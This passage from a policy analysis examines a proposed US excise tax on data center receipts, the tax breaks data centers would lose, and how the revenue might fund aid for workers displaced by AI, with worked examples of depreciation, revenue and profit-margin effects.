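Disputes over actual receipts would continue under the deemed minimum, because the tax would still apply to actual receipts when they are higher. Cloud companies often sell computing, software and technical support for one price. They might assign most of that price to the software and as little as possible to the data center. When a customer's work runs at several sites, they would also have to divide the receipts among them, and they could shift receipts on paper to sites where the minimum exceeds actual receipts. Moving $100 million from a site taxed on actual receipts to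 one whose actual receipts are at least $100 million below its minimum would save $3 million in tax.

No minimum applies to smaller operators, so they could lower their tax by having customers pay the utility directly for electricity. The independent operator with $100 million of receipts might collect $30 million of that from customers to cover their electricity. If the customers paid the utility instead, the operator's receipts would fall to $70 million and its tax from $2.4 million to about $1.7 million, even though it provided the same computing. Congress could prevent this by requiring operators to count the cost of electricity that customers buy for use at the site as part of their receipts.

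Enforcing the tax would take skilled auditors. Deloitte reported in August that the Senate had passed a temporary funding bill keeping the IRS budget at about $11.2 billion, roughly 9 percent less than in the previous fiscal year. The deemed minimum would probably reduce the work per site, because purchase records and utility bills are easier to check than a hypothetical price for computing that was not sold. It would also concentrate the hardest audits on a fairly small number of companies, but those companies can afford long disputes.

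A tax on electricity would avoid many of these problems. Public Citizen supported the gross receipts tax but urged the committee's staff to consider adding a federal excise tax on data centers' energy use. It suggested adjusting that tax annually for operators that reduce residential electricity rates by at least 1 percent. The adjustment would be harder to administer than the tax, since utilities and regulators usually set household rates, and an operator would have to show that it caused the reduction. Two data centers that used the same amount of power would also owe the same electricity tax, even if one earned ten times as much from it.

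## The tax breaks data centers would lose

Besides creating the excise tax, Wyden's package would make data centers ineligible for tax breaks that other businesses could still use. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff listed three in August, and the committee's October release lists a different set of three.

| Tax break | Who benefits directly | August white paper | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
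| 100 percent bonus depreciation | The owner of the equipment | Named | Named |
| Opportunity zone benefits | Investors with capital gains | Named | Named |
| Research credit | The company paying for the research | Not named | Named |
| Favorable treatment of rents paid to real estate investment trusts | The trust's shareholders | Named | Not named |

Both lists may be incomplete. In August the staff left room for additions, and the October list begins with "such as". The draft text could still include the real estate trust rule, but this is unconfirmed.

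In August the staff proposed ending the breaks only for new construction, so existing data centers would keep theirs. The October release does not state that limit, but its heading refers to tax breaks for "Data Center Construction", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the limit still applies.

### Bonus depreciation

A business normally deducts the cost of a long-lasting machine over several years, which is called depreciation. Bonus depreciation now lets it deduct the full cost in the year the machine enters use. Congress created the rule in 2002 as a temporary stimulus, with a deduction of 30 percent of the cost. The rate reached 100 percent under a 2017 law, then fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, restored the 100 percent rate for property placed in service after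 January 19, 2025, according to the accounting firm BDO's guide *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. The law also made that rate permanent.

A company can use the rule for a data center's servers and networking gear and for much of its cooling and backup power equipment. It generally can't use the rule for the building's shell, which it deducts over 39 years, or for land, which it can't depreciate. In an AI data center, the machines usually cost far more than the building.

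Under the August proposal, assets bought "to build and supply" a new data center would not qualify for the 100 percent deduction. They would presumably return to the ordinary schedules. Servers have a five-year schedule, but the deductions are spread over six tax years because the equipment is treated as entering use halfway through the first year.

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, deducting the full cost saves $210 million in tax, whenever the deductions come. With bonus depreciation, the company saves it all in the first year. The table shows the savings under the ordinary schedule, discounted to their first-year value at 8 percent a year.

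| Year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $42.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 2 | 32% | $67.2 million | $62.2 million |
| 3 | 19.2% | $40.3 million | $34.6 million |
| 4 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | $19.2 million |
| 5 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | $17.8 million |
| 6 | 5.76% | $12.1 million | $8.2 million |
| Total | 100% | $210.0 million | $184.0 million |

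The company still saves $210 million in total, but the delay costs it about $26 million in present value, or 2.6 percent of the price of the servers. Its tax bill rises by $168 million in the first year, and it recovers that money over the next five years.

The delay would cost about $14 million at a 4 percent discount rate and about $36 million at 12 percent. It would cost more for property with a longer depreciation schedule. Roads, fences and some power equipment are on a 15-year schedule, and losing bonus depreciation on $1 billion of such property would cost about $79 million at the 8 percent rate. A company with no taxable profit would lose less, because it has no tax bill for the first-year deduction to reduce.

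The rule may cover some of that power equipment because of the word "supply." Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* describes a data center that is adding batteries to store energy from its rooftop solar panels. Those batteries could count as assets that supply the data center, but the staff did not say whether they meant supplying electricity, computing equipment or both.

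"New data center" needs a definition too. If a company replaced every server in a data center that opened in 2015, the August wording would apparently let it keep the full deduction, because only the machines would be new. That would give the company a reason to refit or expand old sites instead of building new ones. The staff also didn't say whether a site that opens in 2028 would still count as new when its owner replaces the servers in 2033.

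The change would apply only to federal tax. Many states do not follow the 2025 law, according to BDO, so some data centers already use slower schedules on their state returns.

### What technology companies have saved

No published figure shows how much the largest companies have saved from bonus depreciation on data centers alone. The available figures cover more than data centers, and some combine many tax breaks. In September, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley asked Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, to disclose their deductions for AI and data centers under the 2025 law (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*).

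The largest estimate comes from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank. In *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, Gardner (2026) calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid federal income tax equal to 4.9 percent of their $315 billion in US profits for 2025. At the 21 percent corporate rate, they would have owed about $66 billion, $51 billion more than they paid. That gap includes every tax break the companies used, not just those for data centers, and much of Tesla's equipment makes cars.

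Accelerated depreciation cut Meta's 2025 taxes by $5 billion, more than any other break the company reported, according to ITEP. That figure includes more than bonus depreciation. Almazora reported that Meta's federal income tax payments fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, on roughly the same profit. Depreciation probably explains much, but not all, of that $6.8 billion drop.

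Most of Meta's $5 billion saving is also tax delayed rather than eliminated. In the server example, bonus depreciation cuts the first year's tax by $168 million but is worth only $26 million once the later, larger tax bills are counted. If all of Meta's saving came from similar equipment, the saving would be worth about $800 million on the same basis.

The delay can still continue for years at a company that keeps buying more equipment. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and it planned $135 billion for 2026, according to Quartz. As long as a company's spending keeps rising, each year's new deductions can more than replace those it has already used up and keep its tax payments low.

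The corporate alternative minimum tax, a 15 percent tax on the profits that very large companies report to shareholders, takes back some of the 2025 law's benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* put the reduction in Meta's gains at $16 billion. But the minimum tax allows accelerated depreciation on equipment, so most of the lost benefit probably comes from other provisions, such as the immediate deduction of research costs.

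### Opportunity zones

Opportunity zones are low-income areas where investors can get a tax break on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares. *Opportunity Zone tax breaks for AI data center investment*, an online legal guide, sets out the current rules. An investor who puts a gain into a fund that finances projects in a zone postpones tax on that gain for five years, then pays tax on only part of it. Investors who keep their money in the fund long enough, generally ten years, pay no tax on the fund's growth. The 2025 law made the program permanent and added larger benefits for rural areas.

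Unlike bonus depreciation, the opportunity zone break permanently removes some tax. Suppose an investor sells shares at a $100 million gain and would normally owe 20 percent, or $20 million. If the investor puts the gain into a fund that builds a data center in an ordinary zone, the rules from 2027 exempt 10 percent of it, and the investor pays $18 million after five years. For a rural fund, the exemption is 30 percent and the investor pays $14 million. If the investment then doubles in value and the investor sells after ten years, the second $100 million of gain is tax-free, saving another $20 million.

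The staff's proposal would bar opportunity zone funds from investing in new data centers. The staff argued that data centers bring low-income communities few lasting jobs and little other direct economic benefit. A data center does employ few people for its cost once construction ends. The claim about other direct benefits is less certain, because a data center can bring a poor county substantial property tax unless the county has waived that tax to attract it.

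Losing this tax break may have little effect on hyperscalers. *Rural Data Centers Are in for a Big Federal Tax Break* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, noted that rural projects could get major benefits from 2027 but that some hyperscalers did not seem eager to use them. One likely reason is that the program rewards people and companies with capital gains to invest, so it is of little use to a hyperscaler that builds with operating profits or borrowed money. Losing it would have a larger effect on developers who raise money from wealthy investors.

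### The research credit

The research credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends developing new or improved products and processes. The October release lists this credit but not the separate immediate deduction for domestic research costs, which the 2025 law restored. A $1 million credit saves a corporation the full $1 million, while a deduction of the same size saves it $210,000.

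It is unclear which research the draft would exclude. A narrow rule might cover only work on the data center itself, such as a new cooling system. A broad one might cover any research that uses a data center's computers, including the development of AI models. Current law lets companies count what they pay to use someone else's computers in qualifying research, but not what they spend to buy their own servers.

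Under a common version of the research credit, a company receives 14 percent of the amount by which its research spending exceeds half of its average over the previous three years. An AI lab that spends $1 billion every year on rented computing for qualifying research could claim $70 million a year, before an offsetting reduction in its deductions. By comparison, bonus depreciation on $1 billion of servers is worth $26 million. The research credit would also go to the lab, which may not operate a data center.

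A broad exclusion would be hard to limit to new buildings, because a lab can run the same experiment in an old data center or a new one.

### Rents paid to real estate investment trusts

A real estate investment trust, or REIT, is a company that owns mainly real estate and must pay out at least 90 percent of its taxable income to shareholders. It pays no corporate income tax on the profits it distributes. Investors use REITs to own shares in offices, apartments and warehouses, and several large ones specialize in data centers.

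Suppose a REIT leases a new building to a data center operator and makes a taxable profit of $60 million a year. It distributes all of it and pays no corporate tax, though most of its shareholders pay tax on their dividends. The staff's August proposal would deny this treatment to rents from new data centers. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the REIT would owe $12.6 million, leaving $47.4 million to distribute. A pension fund that pays no tax on its dividends would bear its full share of that loss. Individual shareholders would lose a little less, because ordinary corporate dividends generally face lower personal tax rates than REIT dividends.

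The consequences would be harsher if Congress stopped treating the rents as real estate income. A REIT must get at least 75 percent of its gross income from real estate, so a trust that received more than a quarter of its income from new data centers could lose its REIT status for all its properties. The staff didn't say which approach they intended. Roundtable Weekly argued that the proposal would effectively keep investors from taking part in new data centers through REITs.

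The staff's wording may also miss some of the largest data center REITs. It refers to rents paid "by new data centers", which fits a REIT that leases a building to an operator. In a colocation center, the REIT may run the site itself and collect payments from the companies whose servers are inside, which are customers rather than data centers.

### How the package compares with S. 5054

Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5054, would deny only one of these breaks, bonus depreciation. As introduced, it would apply to a data center with at least one graphics processing unit, the type of chip most often used for AI, if at least 20 percent of the facility is used to develop or operate AI. The bill doesn't specify whether the 20 percent is measured by floor space, electricity or computing time.

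The bill exempts data centers with Gold or Platinum certification under LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. It also lets the Secretary of Energy and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency approve an equivalent or stricter standard. A company buying $1 billion of servers would gain about $26 million by certifying the building, which could easily justify the cost of better cooling or insulation. But a certified data center can still use a huge amount of electricity, and certification doesn't help workers who lose their jobs. Wyden's August proposal has no such exemption.

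S. 5054 would apply to all property that goes into use after the bill becomes law, including new servers in old buildings. Wyden's August proposal would cover only new data centers, whether or not they run AI. Either could affect more equipment than the other, depending on how much companies spend refitting old sites.

Warner would also require operators of data centers that draw at least 25 megawatts to report their water and electricity use every year. Operators who knowingly withhold or falsify a report could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day. The reports would inform the public about the burden on local communities, which Wyden's tax changes would not do.

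*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimated that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, including about $26 billion in the first four years. By 2034 the bill would be reducing federal revenue each year, because companies would be taking the deductions it had delayed. The estimate assumes that half of data centers meet the AI threshold and that a tenth of the otherwise eligible ones are certified. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion.

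Wyden's proposed limits on bonus depreciation would produce a similar pattern, although these figures do not measure his proposal. Congress would get much of the money early, which could help if AI displaced many workers in the next few years, but it could not rely on the same source to pay for a permanent program.

A House bill is closer to Wyden's list. Representatives Kristen McDonald Rivet, Don Davis and Chris Pappas introduced it on September 17 to deny data centers both bonus depreciation and opportunity zone benefits, according to Pappas's office in *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026). It would not change the tax treatment of REIT rents or the research credit. Because revenue bills must begin in the House, the bill could become a starting point for negotiations with Wyden.

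### Subsidies or general rules

In August the staff called these incentives "unnecessary and wasteful" amid the building boom. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026) supported removing all three of the August breaks. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper by Ramzanali (2026), described the AI boom as partly funded by preferential tax policies.

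Roundtable Weekly argued that these are general, long-standing rules for many kinds of investment, so taking them from data centers alone would be a "discriminatory" penalty rather than the end of a subsidy. Lautz and colleagues made a similar case about bonus depreciation, arguing that a neutral tax code lets every business recover its investment costs and then taxes the profits. They also argued that existing taxes will capture much of the gain from AI.

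That objection is strongest for bonus depreciation and REITs. A factory owner can deduct a robot immediately, and a REIT can own a shopping mall, so neither rule was written to favor data centers. The objection is weaker for opportunity zones, which have existed only since 2017 and deliberately favor some places over others. Congress already bars the program from supporting certain businesses, including golf courses, casinos and liquor stores. Adding data centers to that list would fit the program's design if data centers do little for the people who live in the zones.

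Whether bonus depreciation is a subsidy depends partly on the tax system it is compared with. Compared with an income tax that allows deductions only as equipment wears out, an immediate deduction is a subsidy. Many economists prefer a tax that lets businesses deduct investments immediately and then taxes everything the investments earn. Under that system, a project that just breaks even before tax also breaks even after tax.

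For data centers built with borrowed money, the current rules can amount to a subsidy even by the standard that favors immediate deductions, because companies can usually deduct their interest too. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 6 percent for a one-year project that returns $106 million. Deducting the $100 million immediately saves $21 million in tax now, and the tax on the return is $22.26 million a year later, which has the same present value at 6 percent. Deducting the $6 million of interest saves another $1.26 million, even though the project made no profit before tax.

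A tax break can apply to businesses generally and still be unnecessary for one industry. The staff's claim concerns whether companies would build data centers without the breaks, while the industry's reply is mainly about equal treatment. Evidence on investment can test the staff's claim, but it cannot settle whether it is fair to single out one industry.

### Would companies build less?

Recent history gives the staff some support. They put the start of the boom's fastest phase at the end of 2023, when the bonus deduction had fallen to 80 percent and was due to fall further. Companies kept building as it dropped to 60 percent and then 40 percent. But demand for AI was rising so quickly that it could have hidden an effect from the shrinking deduction, and some companies may have expected Congress to restore the full deduction.

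Research covering many industries has found that bonus depreciation increases investment. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Eric Zwick and James Mahon, 2017), a study of more than 120,000 American companies, estimated that the deduction raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to ineligible equipment, by about 10 percent from 2001 to 2004 and about 17 percent from 2008 to 2010.

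The effect on hyperscalers would probably be smaller than those averages. Zwick and Mahon found that small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and that companies responded mainly when the deduction gave them cash immediately. Hyperscalers are very large and can borrow easily. Servers also have a short depreciation schedule, so the deduction is worth less for them than for longer-lived equipment. And the study covered temporary incentives, which can lead companies to buy equipment earlier without buying more overall.

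After tax savings, $1 billion of servers costs $790 million with bonus depreciation and $816 million without it. Losing the break would therefore raise the cost by $26 million, or about 3.3 percent. If purchases fell by the same percentage, the drop would be small compared with the growth in construction, which has quadrupled in four years. Even if purchases fell by three times that percentage, they would drop by only about a tenth.

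Lautz and colleagues also predicted that Warner's bill would reduce the economy's long-run output by less than 0.05 percent. But other taxes would raise less in a smaller economy, which cuts the bill's ten-year revenue from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion. Data center investment could fall by a much larger percentage than output, but their published estimates don't include that figure.

Smaller profitable operators could have more trouble. In the server example, the first-year tax bill rises by $168 million, and a company that cannot easily borrow that much might have to cancel a project. A fast-growing cloud company that is still losing money would see little change in its taxes at first, because it has no profit to deduct the servers from.

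## How the money would reach displaced workers

Wyden has given the excise tax and the worker bill a common purpose, but he hasn't announced any provision that connects them. The Senate Finance Committee's October release links the tax to worker aid only in its heading. The paragraph on the tax doesn't mention workers, and the description of the worker bill doesn't mention data centers. The committee announced no trust fund, appropriation or rule reserving the tax revenue for workers.

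Either draft text could still guarantee that the money would go to workers. Such a guarantee would be an obvious selling point, so its absence from the release suggests that neither draft has one. But this is weak evidence, because the release covers the tax in a single paragraph that also leaves out the rate.

The August commitment was less specific. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff described the excise tax revenue only as long-term funding for "workers and communities nationwide" and were still asking how to use it. They named no particular use for the money from ending tax breaks. Public Citizen responded by suggesting other uses for the revenue, including lower utility rates for households and grants for clean energy and efficiency. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complained that lawmakers were choosing among taxes before deciding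 what they wanted to achieve.

Congress could also pass one draft without the other. If it passed only the tax, with no rule about how to spend the revenue, the money would be available for Medicaid or anything else. If it passed only the worker bill, the government would have to borrow the money or find it elsewhere.

### Earmarked and general revenue

Most federal taxes go into the Treasury's general fund, which Congress can spend on any lawful purpose. Congress can also earmark a tax, which means writing into law that its revenue may be spent only on a specific purpose. It usually does this by creating a trust fund, an account on the government's books, and crediting the revenue to it. Federal gasoline taxes, for example, go mainly into the Highway Trust Fund.

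Congress must appropriate money from a trust fund, either year by year or permanently, before the Treasury can spend it, because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. A law must also set out which workers qualify and how much they receive. Without such a law, Congress could put $5 billion of data center taxes in a fund for displaced workers, and they would have no benefit to apply for.

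Wyden could earmark revenue for displaced workers by adding a short clause to his draft, similar to one in Rep. Andrea Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. That bill would tax the electricity that data centers use and assign a fifth of the revenue to a fund under section 9507 of the tax code, which governs the Superfund for cleaning up hazardous waste. The tax is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million, and about $1.8 million of it would go to the fund.

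Even an earmark wouldn't guarantee that workers get more help. If Congress spent $5 billion a year on retraining, added $3 billion from a new earmarked tax, then cut the original funding by the same amount, all the tax revenue would go to retraining, as the law requires, but the total would still be $5 billion.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

A bill introduced in September by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, links funding to aid much more explicitly. The Make AI Work for Americans Act would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay for a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

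Kelly's office published statements from supporters in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said a "Big Tech tax" would contribute directly to workers and communities through the AI Horizon Fund. Al Sharpton, president of the civil rights group National Action Network, listed job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

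| | Wyden's two drafts | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and worker aid in one bill | No | Yes |
| Dedicated fund | None announced | AI Horizon Fund |
| Stated beneficiaries | Workers, according to the release's heading | Workers, jobseekers and communities |
| If Congress passes only the tax | Revenue could go to any purpose, unless the text reserves it | It would have to remove the worker aid from the bill first |

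Kelly's fund is meant for workers in general more than for people who have lost jobs to AI. Weingarten praised it for helping people at every stage of their careers, and communities could claim part of the money too. Aid for a laid-off translator could therefore compete with a training program for high school graduates. Wyden's worker bill has a narrower program for people displaced by AI, but no announced source of money.

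### What the worker bill would pay for

The committee describes four main parts of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act: minimum standards for state benefits, longer benefits in downturns, a jobseeker's allowance, and Transition Wages.

States set most of the rules for unemployment insurance, including how much it pays and for how long. Florida, for example, pays at most $275 a week and limits benefits to 12 weeks when unemployment is low, while many other states allow 26. If a federal minimum standard required 26 weeks, a Florida worker receiving the maximum weekly benefit could collect $7,150 instead of $3,300.

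The new bill may keep many of the standards in Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet's earlier bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*. That bill would end waiting weeks, the unpaid period at the start of a claim, and create an allowance for dependents. It also covers short-time compensation, which pays partial benefits when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs. If AI reduced the work in an office by a fifth, for example, the employer could move everyone to a four-day week and let unemployment insurance replace part of the lost pay.

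**Longer benefits in downturns.** According to Blake, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. It isn't clear whether the threshold refers to the national rate or each state's. The national rate has been that high in only four periods since 1948: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2020 pandemic.

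Serious job losses from AI might not push unemployment to the 8.5 percent threshold. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so if 2 million of them lost their jobs and didn't find new ones, an unemployment rate of 4.5 percent would rise to only about 5.7 percent. The bill may provide fewer added weeks of benefits at lower unemployment rates, with 8.5 percent as the top of a scale, but this isn't clear from the reported details.

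**The jobseeker's allowance** is for people outside regular unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. Senator Michael Bennet (2025) described the version in the 2025 bill as a permanent federal program that would also cover people looking for their first job. Covering them matters because a company that adopts AI can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. The 2025 allowance would have started at $250 a week in 2027, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and risen when unemployment was high. The amount in the October draft is unconfirmed.

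**Transition Wages** would support displaced workers while they study or retrain for better-paying jobs. Blake reported up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cited a Roll Call report that described up to two years of income support and a pilot program for tuition. The two durations are hard to reconcile. Adding 26 weeks to the 52 weeks of benefits available in a deep downturn gives 78 weeks, or a year and a half. The total would be two years if the 52 weeks came on top of the usual 26, but CBS News described the change as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, which implies that the usual 26 are included.

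Transition Wages would also require someone to decide why a worker lost a job. The committee's release refers to workers displaced by "AI disruption", while Blake refers to technological change, which could also cover a warehouse worker replaced by a conveyor belt. Even under the narrower wording, the cause will often be disputed. For example, a retailer might install a customer service chatbot, have a bad year, and then lay off 500 call center staff. The retailer could blame weak sales while the staff blame the chatbot, and both may have contributed.

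Congress has tried a test like this before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers harmed by foreign competition, the Labor Department had to certify that trade had contributed to a group's layoffs. Congress let the department's authority to certify new groups lapse in 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Most of Wyden's bill takes that approach, since regular benefits and the jobseeker's allowance don't depend on whether AI caused the job loss.

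### Who pays for unemployment insurance now

Employers pay for most unemployment insurance through state and federal payroll taxes. The state taxes fund regular benefits. Each state sets its own rates, and an employer whose former workers claim more benefits generally pays a higher rate. The money goes into the state's account in the federal Unemployment Trust Fund, and the state can withdraw it only to pay benefits. Unemployment insurance therefore already has an earmarked tax, but data centers pay it only as employers, and they have few employees.

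The federal tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. Employers in states that follow federal rules normally get a credit that cuts the rate to 0.6 percent, or $42 per worker. The revenue covers the states' administrative costs, loans to states whose accounts run out, and the federal share of extended benefits, which add weeks of payments when a state's unemployment is high.

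Congress has also used general revenue in major crises. In 2020, for example, the federal government paid $600 a week on top of state benefits. Congress had to pass a new law to do this, whereas Wyden's bill would write longer benefits into permanent law before the next downturn.

If Congress required states to pay higher regular unemployment benefits and changed nothing else, the states would have to cover the cost from their own payroll taxes. A restaurant in Florida could then pay more payroll tax for each waiter, while the data center tax went to the federal government. To prevent this, Congress would have to send some of the data center revenue to the states' accounts or pay for the added benefits directly.

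Under current law, the federal government and the states normally split the cost of extended benefits equally, so each pays $225 of a $450 weekly benefit. Bennet's 2025 text would have made the federal government pay all $450. If the October draft keeps that rule, federal costs will rise even if workers get nothing extra, because federal money will replace state spending.

States would probably still make many of the payments, since they already run the claims systems. Some of those systems broke down under the number of claims in 2020, and Wyden called the current support "brittle and out of date". Even a well-funded federal program could be of little use to a worker whose state takes three months to process a claim. Most of the 2025 bill's provisions would have started in January 2027 to give states time to prepare.

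### How much the tax might cover

As of early December, there was no known official or independent estimate of what Wyden's excise tax would raise or what the worker bill would cost. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) gives costs for a different plan to protect workers from AI, so its figures can't be used as estimates for Wyden's.

A Virginia proposal gives a sense of how much money charging data centers could raise. A state Senate committee proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' diesel generators and expected it to raise $582 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The first figure is smaller partly because the fee would have started halfway through the fiscal year. Virginia has more data centers than any other state,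 but scaling up these figures wouldn't give a useful national estimate because a generator fee is very different from a tax on receipts.

The August design allows a rough estimate of revenue, with several assumptions. In the earlier example, a hyperscaler's site with $4 billion of assets owed $36.3 million a year under the deemed minimum, at an illustrative rate of 3 percent. The $700 billion that the Democratic staff projected hyperscalers would spend on data centers in 2026 would pay for 175 such sites, which together would owe about $6.4 billion a year at that rate, or about $2.1 billion at 1 percent.

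That result could be too high, because some of the $700 billion will pay for data centers abroad. It could also be too low, because it omits data centers built before 2026, smaller operators, and any site whose actual receipts exceed the minimum. Another year of construction on the same scale would add a similar amount.

The table gives equally rough costs for three parts of the worker bill. The $250 payment is from the 2025 version. The number of people, the $450 payment and the 26 weeks of the jobseeker's allowance are assumptions.

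| Use | People | Weekly payment | Weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker's allowance | 1 million | $250 | 26 | $6.5 billion |
| Transition Wages | 500,000 | $450 | 26 | $5.9 billion |
| Extra weeks in a deep recession | 4 million | $450 | 26 | $46.8 billion |

On these assumptions, $6.4 billion a year would almost pay for the allowance or fully pay for Transition Wages, but not both. Covering both at a 3 percent rate would take about $412 billion of taxable receipts. Longer benefits for 4 million people, little more than a quarter of those out of work at 8.5 percent unemployment, would cost more than seven times the annual revenue. The excise tax could plausibly pay for a targeted program in ordinary years, but aid during a recession on that scale would require other money.

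Ending tax breaks would also raise revenue, mostly in the early years. If Wyden's limits on them raised as much as the Tax Foundation expects from Senator Warner's bill, they would bring in about $6.5 billion a year for the first four years. Congress would have to decide separately whether to spend that money on workers, since the October heading links only the excise tax to them.

### When job losses and receipts move apart

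If employers replace workers by buying far more computing, a tax on data centers is a good match for worker aid because receipts rise with job losses. But the tax raised per lost job could be small. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 employees with AI that uses $10 million of computing a year. A 3 percent tax would raise $300,000 a year, or $300 per lost job, while supporting one of those workers for 26 weeks at $450 a week would cost $11,700. This company's purchases alone would not fund that aid, but the tax could still raise enough overall because it would continue every year and also apply to computing that replaces nobody.

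Falling computing prices would widen the gap. If the same computing later cost $5 million, the tax would drop to $150 per job. Cheaper AI could also lead other employers to replace more people, so job losses could increase while receipts fell. Receipts would keep growing only if customers bought enough extra computing to offset the lower price.

Receipts could also fall if the AI boom collapsed. Data center operators would lose customers, construction workers would lose their jobs, and a fall in technology shares could push the economy into recession. Unemployment insurance would then cost more while the tax raised less, even if AI had displaced few people.

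The deemed minimum would limit the fall in tax revenue from the largest companies. If receipts at the hyperscaler's site fell from $1.42 billion to $700 million, its tax would fall from $42.6 million to $36.3 million, rather than to $21 million. The company would therefore be taxed on sales it had not made. The minimum would not protect revenue from independent operators not subject to it, or from sites that had closed.

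The opposite mismatch, in which data centers prosper and few people lose their jobs, would be easier to handle. An earmarked fund could build up a reserve, as states try to do with their unemployment accounts in good years. Without an earmark, Congress could spend the money immediately and have nothing set aside when layoffs came. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a rival approach that would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. If AI causes mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in areas including housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Tying aid to mass unemployment avoids spending money on a crisis that never comes, but it could leave out people who lose their jobs in a smaller wave of layoffs.

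A federal fund, financed by an excise tax on coal, pays benefits to miners with black lung disease when no responsible mining company can. For decades, the tax has often failed to cover the costs, and the fund has borrowed repeatedly from the Treasury. Miners have kept receiving benefits because the law entitles them to the money even when the tax doesn't raise enough.

Displaced workers would need the same protection if Congress earmarked the data center tax. If Congress instead limited the longer benefits to what the tax raised, the $6.4 billion in the recession example would come to $1,600 for each of 4 million people, less than four weeks of benefits at $450 a week.

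## What the excise tax would do to prices, profits and investment

The main economic objection to the excise tax is that a company's receipts show little about how much tax it can afford. An operator with $100 million of receipts and $80 million of costs makes $20 million, a profit margin of 20 percent. A 3 percent tax on its receipts comes to $3 million, or 15 percent of that profit. With costs of $95 million, the operator would owe the same $3 million, but that would be 60 percent of its profit. If an operator can't raise its prices or cut its costs, the general rule is:

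**Tax as a share of profit = tax rate ÷ profit margin**

| Profit margin | 1 percent tax | 3 percent tax | 4 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3% of profit | 9% of profit | 11% of profit |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 2% | 50% | 150% | 200% |

A tax that exceeds 100 percent of an operator's profit turns that profit into a loss. An operator already losing $10 million on receipts of $100 million would still owe $3 million at the 3 percent rate, and its loss would grow to $13 million.

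These shares don't include income tax. Companies can usually deduct business excise taxes, though not the one on stock buybacks. With a deduction, the operator with the 20 percent margin would pay $3 million of excise tax, and its federal income tax would fall from $4.2 million to $3.57 million. Its profit after both taxes would drop from $15.8 million to $13.43 million, which is still a 15 percent reduction.

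### Could the tax take all of a data center's profit?

A week after the August white paper, Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation warned that a 4 percent receipts tax could equal 40 percent or even 200 percent of a company's net income, depending on its expenses. Those figures are correct for profit margins of 10 percent and 2 percent, but the margins are illustrations, not estimates of what data centers earn. A 4 percent rate is also near the top of what "low single-digit" could mean. At the same margins, a 1 percent tax would equal 10 percent or 50 percent of net income.

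In September, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more detailed calculation, *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026). It starts from a Tax Foundation model of a stand-alone data center that costs $1 billion, takes in $220 million a year and makes $33 million in profit, a 15 percent margin. Across the 12 places modeled, the data center's estimated federal, state and local taxes range from a total of 24 percent of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. Most of that is property and electricity tax, which an operator owes whether or not it makes a profit.

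Michel added a 3 percent tax on receipts, which comes to $6.6 million, or a fifth of the profit. That brings the total tax to 44 percent of profit in Charlotte and 100 percent in Santa Clara. At a 10 percent margin, the excise tax alone would take 30 percent of profit, and the total tax would exceed 100 percent of profit in four of the 12 places and 90 percent in eight.

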